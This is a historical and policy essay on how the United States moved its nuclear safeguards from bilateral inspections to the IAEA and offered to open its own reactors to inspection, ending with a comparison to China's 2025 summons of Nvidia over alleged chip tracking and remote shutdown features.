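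Buyers could also negotiate for other things at the same time. India had obtained a cheap loan along with its American inspectors at Tarapur. Israel wanted a security guarantee and weapons, and some White House officials suspected that Eshkol was using inspections as a "bargaining card" to get them. *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Lahti, 2008) argues that Israel depended on American support, but that domestic politics prevented American presidents from credibly threatening to cut it sharply. Israel could therefore resist American pressure without losing that support.

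Washington's relationship with Israel also gave it some influence. Neither the United States nor the IAEA had any legal right to inspect Dimona, and the IAEA had no means of persuading Israel to grant one. Kennedy's warning at least got Americans into Dimona. But a government with many other interests in a country may eventually decide that those matter more than inspections. Lahti describes a compromise in which Israel kept its nuclear status ambiguous and the United States sold it conventional arms. In 1969 President Richard Nixon reached a secret understanding with Meir, by then prime minister, that accepted Israel's nuclear weapons as long as Israel did not reveal them, and he ended the visits.

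## The American decision to hand inspections to the IAEA

Buyers' resentment can hardly be the whole reason the United States handed inspections to the IAEA, because many buyers preferred American inspectors. American officials had planned the change since the mid-1950s, but for several years they put more effort into getting other Western suppliers to require safeguards at all.

### The suppliers' common front, 1957 to 1961

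A buyer that disliked inspections could order from whichever country required the fewest, and the countries best able to offer easy terms were friends of the United States. When the United States drafted the IAEA's Statute, it consulted seven governments that had advanced atomic programmes or raw materials: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. From 1957 the United States tried to get the Western suppliers to agree on a common position on safeguards, so that none could win orders by asking for weaker safeguards.

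Natural uranium was a particular difficulty. South Africa exported it and opposed safeguards on it, and in September 1957 American officials were discussing how to raise the subject with the South African government. Canada's talks with France that spring suggest why Canada would not insist on safeguards unless other sellers did too. France was willing to accept Canadian controls in return for a discount on the price of uranium sold without them, and Canada refused.

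The suppliers held talks on nuclear exports in 1958, and officials from five governments met in London in February and March 1959. They disagreed mainly about how intrusive safeguards should be. They eventually settled on a common position that took international opinion into account, so buyers' objections were already affecting what the suppliers would ask for.

Even then, agreement among the suppliers was weak. The United States had already exempted Euratom, and in 1960 Britain and France hesitated to insist on safeguards for India's power station. In January 1961 the IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules, which gave American officials a Board-approved standard that they could ask buyers to accept and competing suppliers to require. Before then, the United States could not have transferred much inspection work to the agency, even if every buyer had been willing.

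### The Smyth committee

In the autumn of 1961 Harlan Cleveland, the assistant secretary of state for international organisations, appointed a committee to review American policy towards the IAEA. Henry Smyth, a physicist who had served as an AEC commissioner, chaired it. The committee finished its report on 19 May 1962. *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962) reprints the report with a hearing held that August.

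The committee expected nuclear power to become competitive soon in places where coal and oil were expensive. It thought large reactors started then could be ready in about 1966 or 1967.

The committee also thought that the original plan for controlling nuclear material had rested on mistaken assumptions. The IAEA's founders had expected demand for nuclear fuel to spread quickly and uranium to remain scarce, so that buyers would depend on a few suppliers who could set the terms. Instead, nuclear power had developed slowly, and prospectors had found large reserves of uranium in the United States and Canada and smaller ones in many other countries. By 1962 the world could produce more uranium than it was likely to need for civil and military use combined. Some producers believed that safeguards hurt their sales. The committee disagreed, but it saw a real possibility that their governments would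 drop safeguards if a customer refused to accept them. It warned that enough such sales could break down the whole system within a few years.

The committee recommended that the United States transfer the activities under its existing bilateral agreements to the IAEA "wherever practical". It argued that this would make consistent safeguards more likely, spare the United States much of the burden of running its own, and make the agency more competent by giving it practice.

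The report comes closest to citing buyers' resentment in its discussion of aid. It says many nations would rather get help through the agency, because a deal with a major nuclear power could carry "both the flavor of paternalism and the hint of dependence". This is a version of the sovereignty objection, but it is about depending on one country for reactors and fuel. The report does not say that buyers had complained about American inspectors.

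Testimony at the August hearing cast doubt on the committee's claim about buyers. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee, said that many foreign governments preferred bilateral agreements and were hard to steer towards the IAEA. Smyth replied, "This is quite correct." Sterling Cole, the agency's former director general, said foreign officials had told him that they would personally rather deal with the United States, which would treat them quickly and generously. But they would prefer to go to the agency because being beholden to any one government was bad politics at home. Cole acknowledged that this was only conversation, and the officials had some reason to be polite about the IAEA when talking to its head. Still, his account explains how both claims could be true, since a government might find American help more convenient and IAEA help easier to defend.

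### Persuasion or conditions

Between 1961 and 1963 the Kennedy administration debated whether to try to persuade each buyer to accept IAEA inspections or to refuse to supply those that would not. Officials had not yet decided when they testified to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in August 1962, and they differed more in emphasis than in aim.

Cleveland said that until recently the government had not put "a whole lot of push" behind involving the IAEA in its bilateral agreements. Officials had assumed that the agency could inspect only what it had supplied or paid for. The State Department now thought that the agency could join the existing agreements as a third party, on terms that varied by country. When the Joint Committee's counsel, David Toll, suggested that buyers would usually choose American inspectors if Washington let them, Cleveland answered that the government did not intend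 to let them choose. The United States could set any conditions it liked, and buyers who objected could go elsewhere.

Leland Haworth, speaking for the AEC, was more cautious. He said many countries had more confidence in the bilateral channel, and he wanted more emphasis on "the voluntary application of IAEA safeguards". But he also believed that an international system had to be in place before nuclear power became widespread, because nobody could establish one afterwards.

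Smyth asked for a clear decision on whether the United States would use the agency or continue to work mainly through bilateral and regional arrangements. But he also defended the words "wherever practical", saying that the State Department and the AEC would have to consider the whole relationship with each country. Cleveland replied that the United States would use the agency, but would decide case by case.

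Cole was the least willing to accept exceptions. He argued that after making one, Washington could not refuse others without causing offence, so it should settle the policy before it set a bad precedent. Yet he also proposed to win buyers over. If the United States subsidised reactor projects under the IAEA, he said, governments would choose the agency because it was cheaper.

India was the first large case. In November 1962 Algie Wells of the AEC told the Joint Committee that the Indians knew the IAEA's role was still under study and that their talks with Washington depended on the outcome. The State Department was circulating a proposed decision that month. Smyth sent his views on the policy on 16 November, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg wrote to the secretary of state on 21 December, and a paper went to a senior State Department official for action on 16 January 1963. The administration chose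 persuasion as the general rule because so many states had misgivings about IAEA safeguards.

The United States put a good deal of pressure on buyers to accept IAEA safeguards. American agreements for cooperation expired, and a buyer that wanted more fuel had to renew them. Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in April 1965 that the United States had granted only short extensions to Israel and other countries while it tried to convince them to accept the IAEA. Israel's first agreement, signed in 1955, ran for five years and was followed by several short extensions, including one of nine months in 1964. Israel got ten years once it had agreed to IAEA safeguards. When a congressman mentioned Israeli press reports that Washington had pressured Israel, Charles Thomas of the State Department said that "pressured" was a difficult word to define, but that the Americans had made "a very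 firm case".

By then the rule had become stricter. Seaborg said the United States would require Indonesia to transfer safeguards to the IAEA if it wanted to renew its agreement, as it did with all its other agreements. A buyer could still refuse the transfer during an agreement's term, but when the term ended it would have to accept IAEA safeguards or lose its American supplies.

Congress had helped harden the American policy of insisting on IAEA safeguards. Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the Joint Committee's subcommittee on agreements for cooperation, said in June 1965 that the committee, after its stand on Tarapur, had strongly encouraged the AEC to insist on IAEA safeguards each time an agreement was renewed. Gore could not see how the United States could ask other nations to accept the policy if it made an exception for a reactor as large as Tarapur's.

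### Which agreements moved

Less than two years after Japan signed the first transfer agreement, Seaborg could name 20 countries that had agreed to IAEA safeguards on American supplies.

| Position in April 1965 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Transfer agreement concluded (12) | Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, South Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, Taiwan, South Africa |
| American supplies received through the IAEA, with its safeguards (5) | Finland, Mexico, Yugoslavia, Pakistan, Congo |
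| IAEA safeguards accepted, transfer not yet concluded (3) | Brazil, India, Israel |
| American inspectors, with transfer required at renewal | Indonesia |
| Own inspectors, with no transfer to the IAEA planned | Euratom |

The 12 are in Seaborg's order, which is not alphabetical and may be the order in which they signed, but he gave a date only for Japan. Japan fits the pattern of pressure least well. Its 1958 agreement was not about to expire, and the AEC and the IAEA were already working out the terms of its transfer in August 1962, before the administration had settled its general policy. Japan, the first buyer to have its inspections transferred, therefore wanted the transfer.

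The change was smaller than the count makes it look. Smyth told the senators that nearly all the bilateral arrangements involved research reactors or very small ones, and that the real test would come over the next four or five years, when large power stations came under the system. By April 1965 the IAEA had inspected about 20 facilities in 11 countries, and some of these inspections were only preparatory visits to check that a country kept proper records.

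The United States was not asking Euratom to accept IAEA inspectors. Thomas said that the two sides had talked only about keeping their systems compatible. The earliest agreements with Britain and Canada contained no inspection rights, so the United States had none under them to transfer to the IAEA.

Indonesia is an odd case because it was a former colony, hostile to American policy and opposed to international safeguards, yet it caused American inspectors no trouble. In 1960 it had co-sponsored India's resolution against the IAEA's safeguards rules. By early 1965 its relations with Washington were so bad that Gore mentioned a forecast of a diplomatic break. But when an AEC inspector visited its small American research reactor that January, the Indonesians received him well and he accounted for all the uranium. Only three kilograms of uranium-235 were involved, so there was little to argue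 about.

The transfers continued into the 1970s. By then governments had agreed on the broader safeguards of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet diplomats had proposed a compromise text for these safeguards on 1 September 1967. According to a U.S. State Department history of the talks, they would not agree to a three-year transition because their instructions allowed only 18 months. The treaty came into force in March 1970, and the CIA's *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971) judged that it had greatly increased the agency's responsibilities.

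The transfers had given the agency inspectors, rules and some experience by the time the treaty's negotiators needed an inspectorate, though nobody seems to have planned this when the transfers began.

### Why the United States made the change

Seaborg described the bilateral safeguards as an interim measure, adopted so that American exports could start without waiting for the IAEA, and the transfers to the agency as their "logical culmination". The agreements support his account, which matters because an official looking back on a successful policy tends to make it sound more deliberate than it was. In 1956 the United States began including a clause in its agreements about consulting on a transfer to an international agency, before the IAEA existed and before American inspectors had visited enough foreign reactors to cause much resentment.

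The United States did little about those clauses for several years, so the original intent does not explain when it acted. It acted once the agency had rules and officials expected a rush of orders for power stations.

They also feared that competition would weaken safeguards. The evidence for this motive is strong because it dates from both before and after the decision. The Smyth committee warned in May 1962 that producers might abandon safeguards to make sales. That summer, Cole told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that one government after another could keep safeguards on paper while assuring its customers that they were "very nominal" and "won't bother you any". If the IAEA ran a single system, suppliers would have no terms of their own to relax. In February 1965 an AEC paper still called competition among suppliers over safeguards a major threat to the system.

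But the United States could not solve this problem by transferring only its own agreements. Other suppliers had to follow, because France could still offer a reactor without inspectors, and a buyer that disliked the IAEA more than it disliked the Americans would find that offer more tempting than before. By April 1965 Britain was transferring its bilateral safeguards to the agency, and suppliers had recently discussed making IAEA safeguards a condition of future sales "wherever practicable". The Americans were accepting some commercial risk to set an example, which is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to please buyers.

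Cost was a minor consideration. The Smyth committee mentioned the burden of running bilateral safeguards, and Toll pointed out that the United States paid for its own inspectors, whereas the IAEA would probably pay for its own. But the United States contributed about 32 per cent of the agency's regular budget and half of its operational budget, so it would have saved less than the full cost of its inspectors. In 1962 Cole, who had run the agency until the previous year, could not remember whether it had settled who would pay. Officials are unlikely to have changed the policy for a saving that nobody had yet calculated. The AEC was also considering charging foreign customers for safeguards, which would have saved it money without transferring inspections to the IAEA.

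American officials believed that an international inspector would be more credible than an American one. Holifield said IAEA inspectors would not necessarily be "a party in interest", and Seaborg said a multilateral system would be more objective than a bilateral one. This was sensible, because the neighbours of an American ally had reason to doubt an American inspector who cleared that ally, and could more easily believe an agency they belonged to.

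Cole also argued that the IAEA was better placed to enforce the rules. If American inspectors caught a buyer cheating, he said, the United States could stop its help and publish the findings, but it would not send an army to seize the reactor. The IAEA could take the matter to the United Nations Security Council through a procedure that its members had already accepted. When Holifield pressed him, Cole conceded that the United States could probably go to the United Nations too, but less quickly. Any permanent member of the Council could also veto action, so the IAEA's advantage was smaller than he suggested.

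The evidence is mixed on whether American officials backed the transfer to advance disarmament. Seaborg told Congress in 1965 that international safeguards would eventually contribute to a broader system of arms limitation, and some officials had earlier seen them as a stopgap until the powers agreed to disarm. But Haworth had told the Joint Committee in 1962 that nobody should confuse the IAEA's system with disarmament, and the Smyth committee called it only one step on a difficult path. Officials welcomed the practice the system would give, but their main argument for the transfer was that more power reactors were coming.

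Some evidence suggests that the buyers' objections helped cause the change. The Smyth committee wrote of paternalism and dependence, Cole's contacts did not want to be beholden to one government, and Holifield had heard that some neutral countries feared accusations of sheltering under an "imperialistic cloak" if they dealt with the United States. But these complaints were mostly about taking American aid. A country that objected to dependence could have avoided it by getting its fuel through the IAEA, which the United States had long allowed.

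In 1964 Israel planned to let its American agreement expire and get both fuel and inspectors through the IAEA. That December it instead asked to keep buying fuel directly from the United States, while accepting the agency's inspectors. By then, American policy did not let buyers choose their inspectors, but they could choose whether to get fuel directly or through the agency.

The policy debate is the best evidence against resentment of American inspectors as the main cause of the transfer to the IAEA. The administration spent two years deciding whether to persuade buyers or compel them, which it would not have done if they had been pressing to be rid of American inspectors. Haworth, Holifield and Smyth all said in 1962 that many buyers preferred bilateral arrangements. Gore said in 1965 that some nations saw IAEA inspection as a symbol of "second-class citizenship in the nuclear world" and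 had balked at the transfer for that reason. His example was India, which had found American inspection acceptable.

The transfer would probably have happened even if no buyer had complained about American inspectors. The United States had planned it from the start, and competition among suppliers gave officials a pressing reason to carry it out. Buyers' dislike of depending on one country gave officials another argument for it, and may have made the policy easier for some governments to accept. Japan is the only buyer on record as actively seeking the change, and its main complaint was not about the inspectors.

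### How objections delayed and weakened the rules

Buyers' objections more clearly delayed the transfer to the IAEA. According to the AEC's paper of February 1965, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed with its hearings, talks with other IAEA members convinced the United States that they would never approve a complex system covering every kind of plant. It therefore asked for the rules in stages, beginning with reactors of less than 100 thermal megawatts. The agency could not take over inspections of larger reactors until 1964, ten years after the United States began planning its bilateral programme.

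Recipients caused only part of this delay. The Soviet bloc had attacked the first rules too, and uranium exporters wanted to protect their sales. The United States had its own difficulty, which Representative Craig Hosmer raised in 1962. Used fuel often came back to American reprocessing plants that also did military work, and IAEA inspectors following the fuel would want to enter those plants. Smyth acknowledged that this was one reason for the words "wherever practical".

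How often inspectors could visit was among the most disputed points in the rules for small reactors. The members agreed on an American proposal that allowed more visits to larger reactors, up to six a year. According to the AEC's paper, the schedule assumed inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of 200 grams of weapons material between visits. A state that took slightly less than this before each visit would need about five years to collect the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. This was a reasonable standard for a small reactor, if the inspectors' measurements were good enough to meet it.

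Ozga takes a harsher view of the system as a whole. She argues that governments repeatedly compromised to protect their political and economic sovereignty, which left the system too weak to reassure everyone. The officials involved knew the compromises weakened it but thought imperfect control was better than none. She is comparing the IAEA with the plans of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned and run the dangerous plants. No government was offering that in the 1960s. The Smyth committee had noticed the same problem, writing that the political acceptability of any system seemed to be "inversely proportional to its effectiveness".

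The IAEA's inspections look better when compared with the American ones they replaced. By July 1965 the AEC was using the IAEA's criteria to decide how often to inspect under its own bilateral agreements. A buyer that kept its American inspectors would therefore have received about as many visits as one that accepted the IAEA's. Any concession on frequency that objectors won at the IAEA must also have applied to American inspections.

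Some of the early concessions did not last. When the agency extended its rules to large reactors and then revised them, its members accepted that inspectors might have to live at some plants and might visit others without notice. The Board unanimously approved the revised text in February 1965, four years after India had voted against the first version. Smyth said that East and West now both strongly supported international safeguards. The Soviet Union had not supported them in 1960.

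Other concessions remained. According to Israeli press reports, Israel had worried that unfriendly members would embarrass it by proposing a series of inspectors it would have to refuse. The agency's 11 inspectors in 1965 included a Russian, a Hungarian and a Pakistani. Under the revised rules, the director general would consult a country before naming inspectors for it, so that it would seldom have to object formally. The AEC supported this right but thought that no country should be able to restrict inspections to citizens of its closest allies.

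The agency also kept its findings confidential, to protect commercial secrets. Thomas told the subcommittee that the United States would not receive the full reports on American-supplied reactors in Israel. As a member of the Board, it would see only what the Board needed to know, unless the inspectors found a violation. Under the bilateral agreements, the AEC's inspectors had reported directly to Washington.

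## American offers to open American reactors to inspection

Buyers that replaced American inspectors with the IAEA's still faced checks that their supplier did not. Reciprocity, in which the supplier accepts the same checks on its own plants, answers the discrimination objection more directly. The United States gave Japan and India limited reciprocity by agreeing that the IAEA could check plutonium from their reactors. It also made broader offers to open its own plants to inspection, covering four small reactors in 1962 and almost its whole civilian nuclear industry in 1967.

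### The schemes of July 1960

The reciprocal scheme that Viscount Hood described in July 1960 would have opened only a small part of Britain's programme to inspection, namely the plutonium from India's used fuel or an equal amount of other material. According to the State Department's record, the British had a bilateral arrangement in mind, so the inspectors would presumably have been Indian. India would have had some assurance that its power station was not adding to Britain's stock of bomb material.

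Hood did not explain in detail why he expected India to refuse, but Nehru's memorandum gave him good grounds. Nehru wanted no safeguards on reactors, and the scheme would have sent inspectors to Britain without removing any from India. Britain could also have kept making weapons from the rest of its plutonium. If India felt that being inspected lowered its prestige, gaining the right to check one store of plutonium in Britain would have done little to restore it. Philip Farley of the State Department said the Americans had considered something similar, and he doubted that India would accept any version that satisfied the United States.

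Every buyer would have seen an American offer to the IAEA, but Farley expected the offer to be modest because of how the United States organised its atomic programme. He presumably meant that the AEC ran civil and military work together, so inspectors would soon have reached buildings the AEC wanted to keep closed.

### Four small reactors and a power station

The first offer was as modest as Farley had expected. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1962) opened four reactors to the agency's inspectors from 1 June 1962. The AEC owned all four, and each was small enough to fall under the agency's 1961 rules. A second agreement with the same title (1964) dropped one of the four reactors and added the much larger Yankee power station.

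| Reactor | Heat output | Routine inspections under the 1962 agreement | Covered by the 1964 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven graphite research reactor, New York | 20 MW | At any time | Yes |
| Brookhaven medical research reactor, New York | 3 MW | Up to 2 a year | Yes |
| Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, Illinois | 40 MW | Up to 4 a year | No |
| Piqua power reactor, Ohio | 45.5 MW | Up to 2 a year | Yes |
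| Yankee power station, Massachusetts | 600 MW | Not included | Yes |

According to the 1962 text, the purpose was to give the agency a "field laboratory". The agency needed one because it had cancelled its checks on Japan's uranium the same month it signed the American agreement.

The 1962 agreement was a much weaker answer to buyers who complained of unequal treatment. It set the limits of inspection building by building. Inspectors could enter the building that housed the Brookhaven graphite reactor but not the laboratory next door, and at the medical reactor they could enter only one block of the research centre. The United States could store other nuclear material at the same sites without inspection, as long as it kept that material separate. It promised not to use the four reactors, or the plutonium they made, for any military purpose, but only for as long as the agreement lasted,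 which was one year for the Illinois reactor and two years for the others. After that, nobody would have a right to inspect the American reactors, whereas American inspectors would return to Japan if Japan's transfer agreement lapsed.

Yankee was a more serious offer. The IAEA's Board extended its rules to large reactors on 26 February 1964. *Atomic Plant to Be Under International Control* (1964), a photograph caption in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported the American plan within about two weeks. Yankee's heat output was more than five times that of the original four reactors combined. It was also a private business in which 12 American companies had invested $57 million, so its owners had commercial reasons to dislike interruptions and leaks of information. Under the rules as the IAEA explained them in 1963, a plant large enough to need more than 12 inspections a year had to admit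 inspectors at all times. Yankee presumably made enough plutonium to qualify. The agency could station inspectors in the United States to watch such a plant continuously, or send them without notice.

The United States could still send Yankee's used fuel to an uninspected plant if it offered the inspectors a substitute, as with the plutonium from Japan and Tarapur. The agreement ran for five years, and either side could end it earlier with six months' notice. A buyer that broke its promises risked losing its fuel, but the IAEA had little power to punish an American breach because it had supplied nothing to Yankee that it could take back.

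The United States sometimes allowed more inspection than it had to. In 1967 the IAEA reported that its inspectors had followed fuel from the Yankee reactor into a reprocessing plant run by Nuclear Fuel Services, an American company. The United States could have kept the inspectors out by substituting other material. They had never before examined the chemical separation of plutonium.

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, told the UN General Assembly's *1381st Plenary Meeting* (1965) that Britain and the United States had each voluntarily arranged for the agency to safeguard one power reactor. By his count, agreements that were complete or nearly complete covered 46 reactors in 21 countries.

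These gestures do not seem to have won over India. It negotiated the Tarapur agreement while the first four American reactors were open to inspection, and the guarantees it asked for were about its own plutonium and the terms other buyers received.

### The inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Until the late 1960s, a country could avoid inspection by doing without foreign nuclear help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, but did not require the same of members that had them.

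The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. American negotiators had first proposed using the date the treaty opened for signature. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the talks, Canada and Britain objected that India could explode a device before that date and then sign as a nuclear-weapon state. The earlier date limited the group to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to accept IAEA safeguards and give up nuclear explosives, even for digging or mining. The nuclear-weapon states promised not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they did not have to admit inspectors.

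Some of this inequality was unavoidable in a treaty meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. When the Italian ambassador complained in February 1967 that Italy would be permanently inferior, Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation. His reply was fair about weapons, but a ban on new nuclear powers did not require the existing ones to keep their civilian reactors closed to inspection.

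The critics also wanted different things. Sweden proposed that the nuclear powers gradually accept safeguards on their peaceful activities. India wanted controls on every member, and its ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, argued that if other countries had to give up peaceful explosions, the nuclear powers should stop making material for weapons. The ambassador of the United Arab Republic complained about Euratom, saying the non-aligned countries could never accept IAEA inspectors while Western Europe inspected itself. Canada feared that its nuclear industry would be at a disadvantage if its competitors escaped inspection.

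The Soviet Union refused to accept safeguards on its own territory, so the United States could not meet these demands in the treaty itself, though it could make a voluntary offer without Soviet consent. When West Germany asked for wording that applied safeguards to all nuclear activities in all countries, American officials refused because Moscow would not agree. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the American side of the negotiations, records that Washington and Moscow quietly shelved the Swedish amendment.

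### Johnson's offer of December 1967

On 21 February 1967, the arms control agency proposed within the government that the United States offer to open American reactors to inspection. Its deputy director, Adrian Fisher, discussed the idea with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and Senator Pastore and Representative Holifield supported it. Pastore doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without safeguards, so the administration had a strong reason to make safeguards acceptable to other countries.

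In March the Americans asked Britain to make the same offer. They said they would leave out facilities only for military and security reasons, apart from uranium enrichment plants, which they would exclude to avoid spreading the technology. They did not think the offer would overload the IAEA, although at about the same time the head of the American delegation, William Foster, was telling the Soviets that the agency had only 12 inspectors.

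The offer to open American plants also depended on other countries accepting the safeguards that the treaty required, as Fisher told the Germans in April. Rusk wrote to the West German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, that a public announcement would come after the two powers had presented a draft treaty with an effective safeguards article.

President Lyndon Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, while the NATO allies were still considering three versions of the article. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept", words that President Jimmy Carter later quoted in a message to the Senate, reproduced by the American Presidency Project. Under the offer, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance" once safeguards applied under the treaty. A British minister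 made a similar statement two days later. Johnson's timing suggests that he hoped to break the deadlock, and Fisher wrote to him on 5 December that the speech might improve the German and Italian positions.

Carter's message describes the offer as an attempt to show that safeguards would not put any country at a commercial disadvantage. The offer answered this complaint better than any other. Inspections take up a company's time and may expose its designs, but the company loses nothing relative to its American and British competitors if they admit the same inspectors. Foster had already argued that the burden was light, telling the West German science minister that two men had needed only two days to inspect Yankee. This was useful evidence about a single visit to a reactor, but less reassuring for a company that expected to run a reprocessing plant, or any plant that inspectors could enter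 at all times.

Even as a commercial concession, the offer was incomplete. France, which competed with West Germany and Italy inside Euratom, did not intend to sign the treaty and would not accept IAEA safeguards on its territory. Euratom officials and the Germans feared that French industry would gain an advantage, but opening American reactors could not prevent that. The Germans also worried that countries with weapons programmes would get civilian benefits from military research. American officials gave them information to show that such benefits had been small, but inspection could not have removed them.

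The offer did nothing to restrict American weapons. The factories that made them and the reactors that produced their plutonium stayed closed to inspectors, and the American government decided which other plants to exclude for national security. An inspector could confirm that Yankee's plutonium was not going into bombs while the United States openly made bombs from other plutonium. Trivedi's proposal to stop producing weapons material would have limited the nuclear powers, but Johnson's offer did not include it.

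### How other governments responded

Canada is the clearest case of a government that the offer helped to persuade. In February 1967, Canadian officials said they might be satisfied if the United States and Britain accepted IAEA safeguards when the treaty opened for signature. In September, their representative told the allies that Canada was prepared to reconsider its objection if the two countries publicly promised to do so. The U.S. Department of State records that he also gave another reason, that the Soviets would not accept safeguards. Canada might therefore have given way eventually without the offer. But it had said seven months earlier that such an offer might satisfy it, so the offer probably made a difference.

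West Germany welcomed the offer without dropping its demands. In September its ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, had said that the prospect of such an offer made the American draft less discriminatory. Brandt called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls", and Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger sent a friendly letter. On 6 December, four days after the speech, Grewe was still asking for assurances that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. The Italian president also welcomed the speech, but Italy would not support any of the three versions of the safeguards article.

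The deadlock ended in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted the version that most Euratom countries preferred. The Americans and Soviets also agreed that Euratom could negotiate its own arrangement with the IAEA. The Europeans seem to have cared more about protecting Euratom than about seeing inspectors in American plants.

The offer may have had more effect in Washington. On 5 December Farley, by then a deputy assistant secretary of state, suggested replacing the compulsory safeguards with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He argued that compulsory safeguards added a discriminatory element to the treaty and gave only marginal assurance, because they covered only the plants that countries declared. The arms control agency opposed him, partly because the president had already made his offer in public. The United States would have found it awkward to stop asking others to accept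 inspection after promising to accept it itself.

The offer could not resolve other objections. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty, and inspections in Massachusetts would still have left Brazil subject to foreign inspectors. India feared China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and wanted a credible guarantee against nuclear attack. India, which never signed the treaty, also continued to object to discrimination, which the offer only partly addressed because it was voluntary and limited to civilian plants.

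### The agreement that followed

Johnson's offer took 13 years to come into effect. Carter sent the resulting agreement with the IAEA to the Senate in 1978, and it entered into force in December 1980. He stressed in his message that the treaty did not oblige the United States to accept safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities, so the agreement was a voluntary concession.

Under the agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and can remove any that become important to national security. The agency chooses which ones to inspect, and has usually chosen only a few at a time. This is a sensible use of a small inspectorate, because other countries learn very little from a check that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons is not diverting plutonium from a power station. But the commercial burden is far from equal, because Japanese power companies have to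 admit inspectors regularly, while most American ones only have to accept that the IAEA might choose their plant.

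## China's objection to tracking in Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to explain the risk that imported American chips might report their location or be shut down from abroad. This differed from the objections of nuclear buyers, which concerned inspectors who visited in person. No American law required either feature, so Beijing may have had other reasons for discouraging purchases.

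### Location reporting and remote disabling

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Companies link thousands of them to build AI models (training) and to run finished models for users (inference). The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) quotes John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China and feared that China would use American chips to train models that would "power its military, censor its people, and undercut American innovation". Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the American limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then let sales resume about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia.

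Smugglers move restricted chips into China through other countries, so American officials want a way to tell where a chip is. One proposed method uses pings, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a request and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have caused the delay. Pings can therefore confirm that a chip is somewhere near Singapore, for example, but cannot identify the building.

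Unlike location reporting, remote disabling would require the chip to obey a command to stop, or to run only while someone abroad kept renewing its permission. Location reporting resembles an inspector's visit, but remote disabling is closer to cutting off a reactor's fuel. The United States could always threaten to withhold uranium from Tarapur, but a chip needs no fuel, and a company that has bought an ordinary one can keep using it even if the United States objects. A shutdown command would give the United States power over the owner that it otherwise loses once the chip is sold.

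In July 2025 the American government's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification, which means confirming that an exported chip is where its licence says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, also concerned location. Neither proposed a way to switch chips off, although Nvidia acknowledged that some policymakers wanted one.

### The summons of July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China linked its complaint to these proposals. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its notice, in which the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a device that its owner has not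 authorised) in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

The regulator cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. All three let officials summon a company and make it fix the problem when they find a significant risk. According to Geopolitechs, a summons is not normally a penalty, and Nvidia could expect a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) under these laws.

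When the regulator summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of the company, which would have been much more serious. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed such a review in 2023, seven weeks after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became wary of it.

The H20 was an odd chip to suspect of tracking, because location checks are meant to catch chips that should not be in China, and Nvidia could sell the H20 there legally. American officials would have learned little from a signal that one was near Beijing, though they might have learned more from a precise address if it belonged to a military laboratory. A remote shutdown would have mattered wherever the chip was, so the regulator's complaint makes more sense as a fear that the chips could be disabled than as a fear that they could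 be tracked.

### Nvidia's denial and the missing evidence

The regulator's notice described no flaw and included no test results or other technical evidence. If the technology was mature, Nvidia could have built it into a chip, but that does not show that it did so in the H20.

Chinese commentators were also guessing. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reports that Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks". The columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia might already have added tracking, because its chips have private areas where the data is encrypted. This is a reason for caution, but it would apply to any chip whose contents the buyer cannot read.

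Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It issued a Chinese version on 6 August, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). In a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that hackers would exploit any shutdown switch built into a chip. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government a backdoor and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia distinguished such features from monitoring software that customers knowingly run and control themselves.

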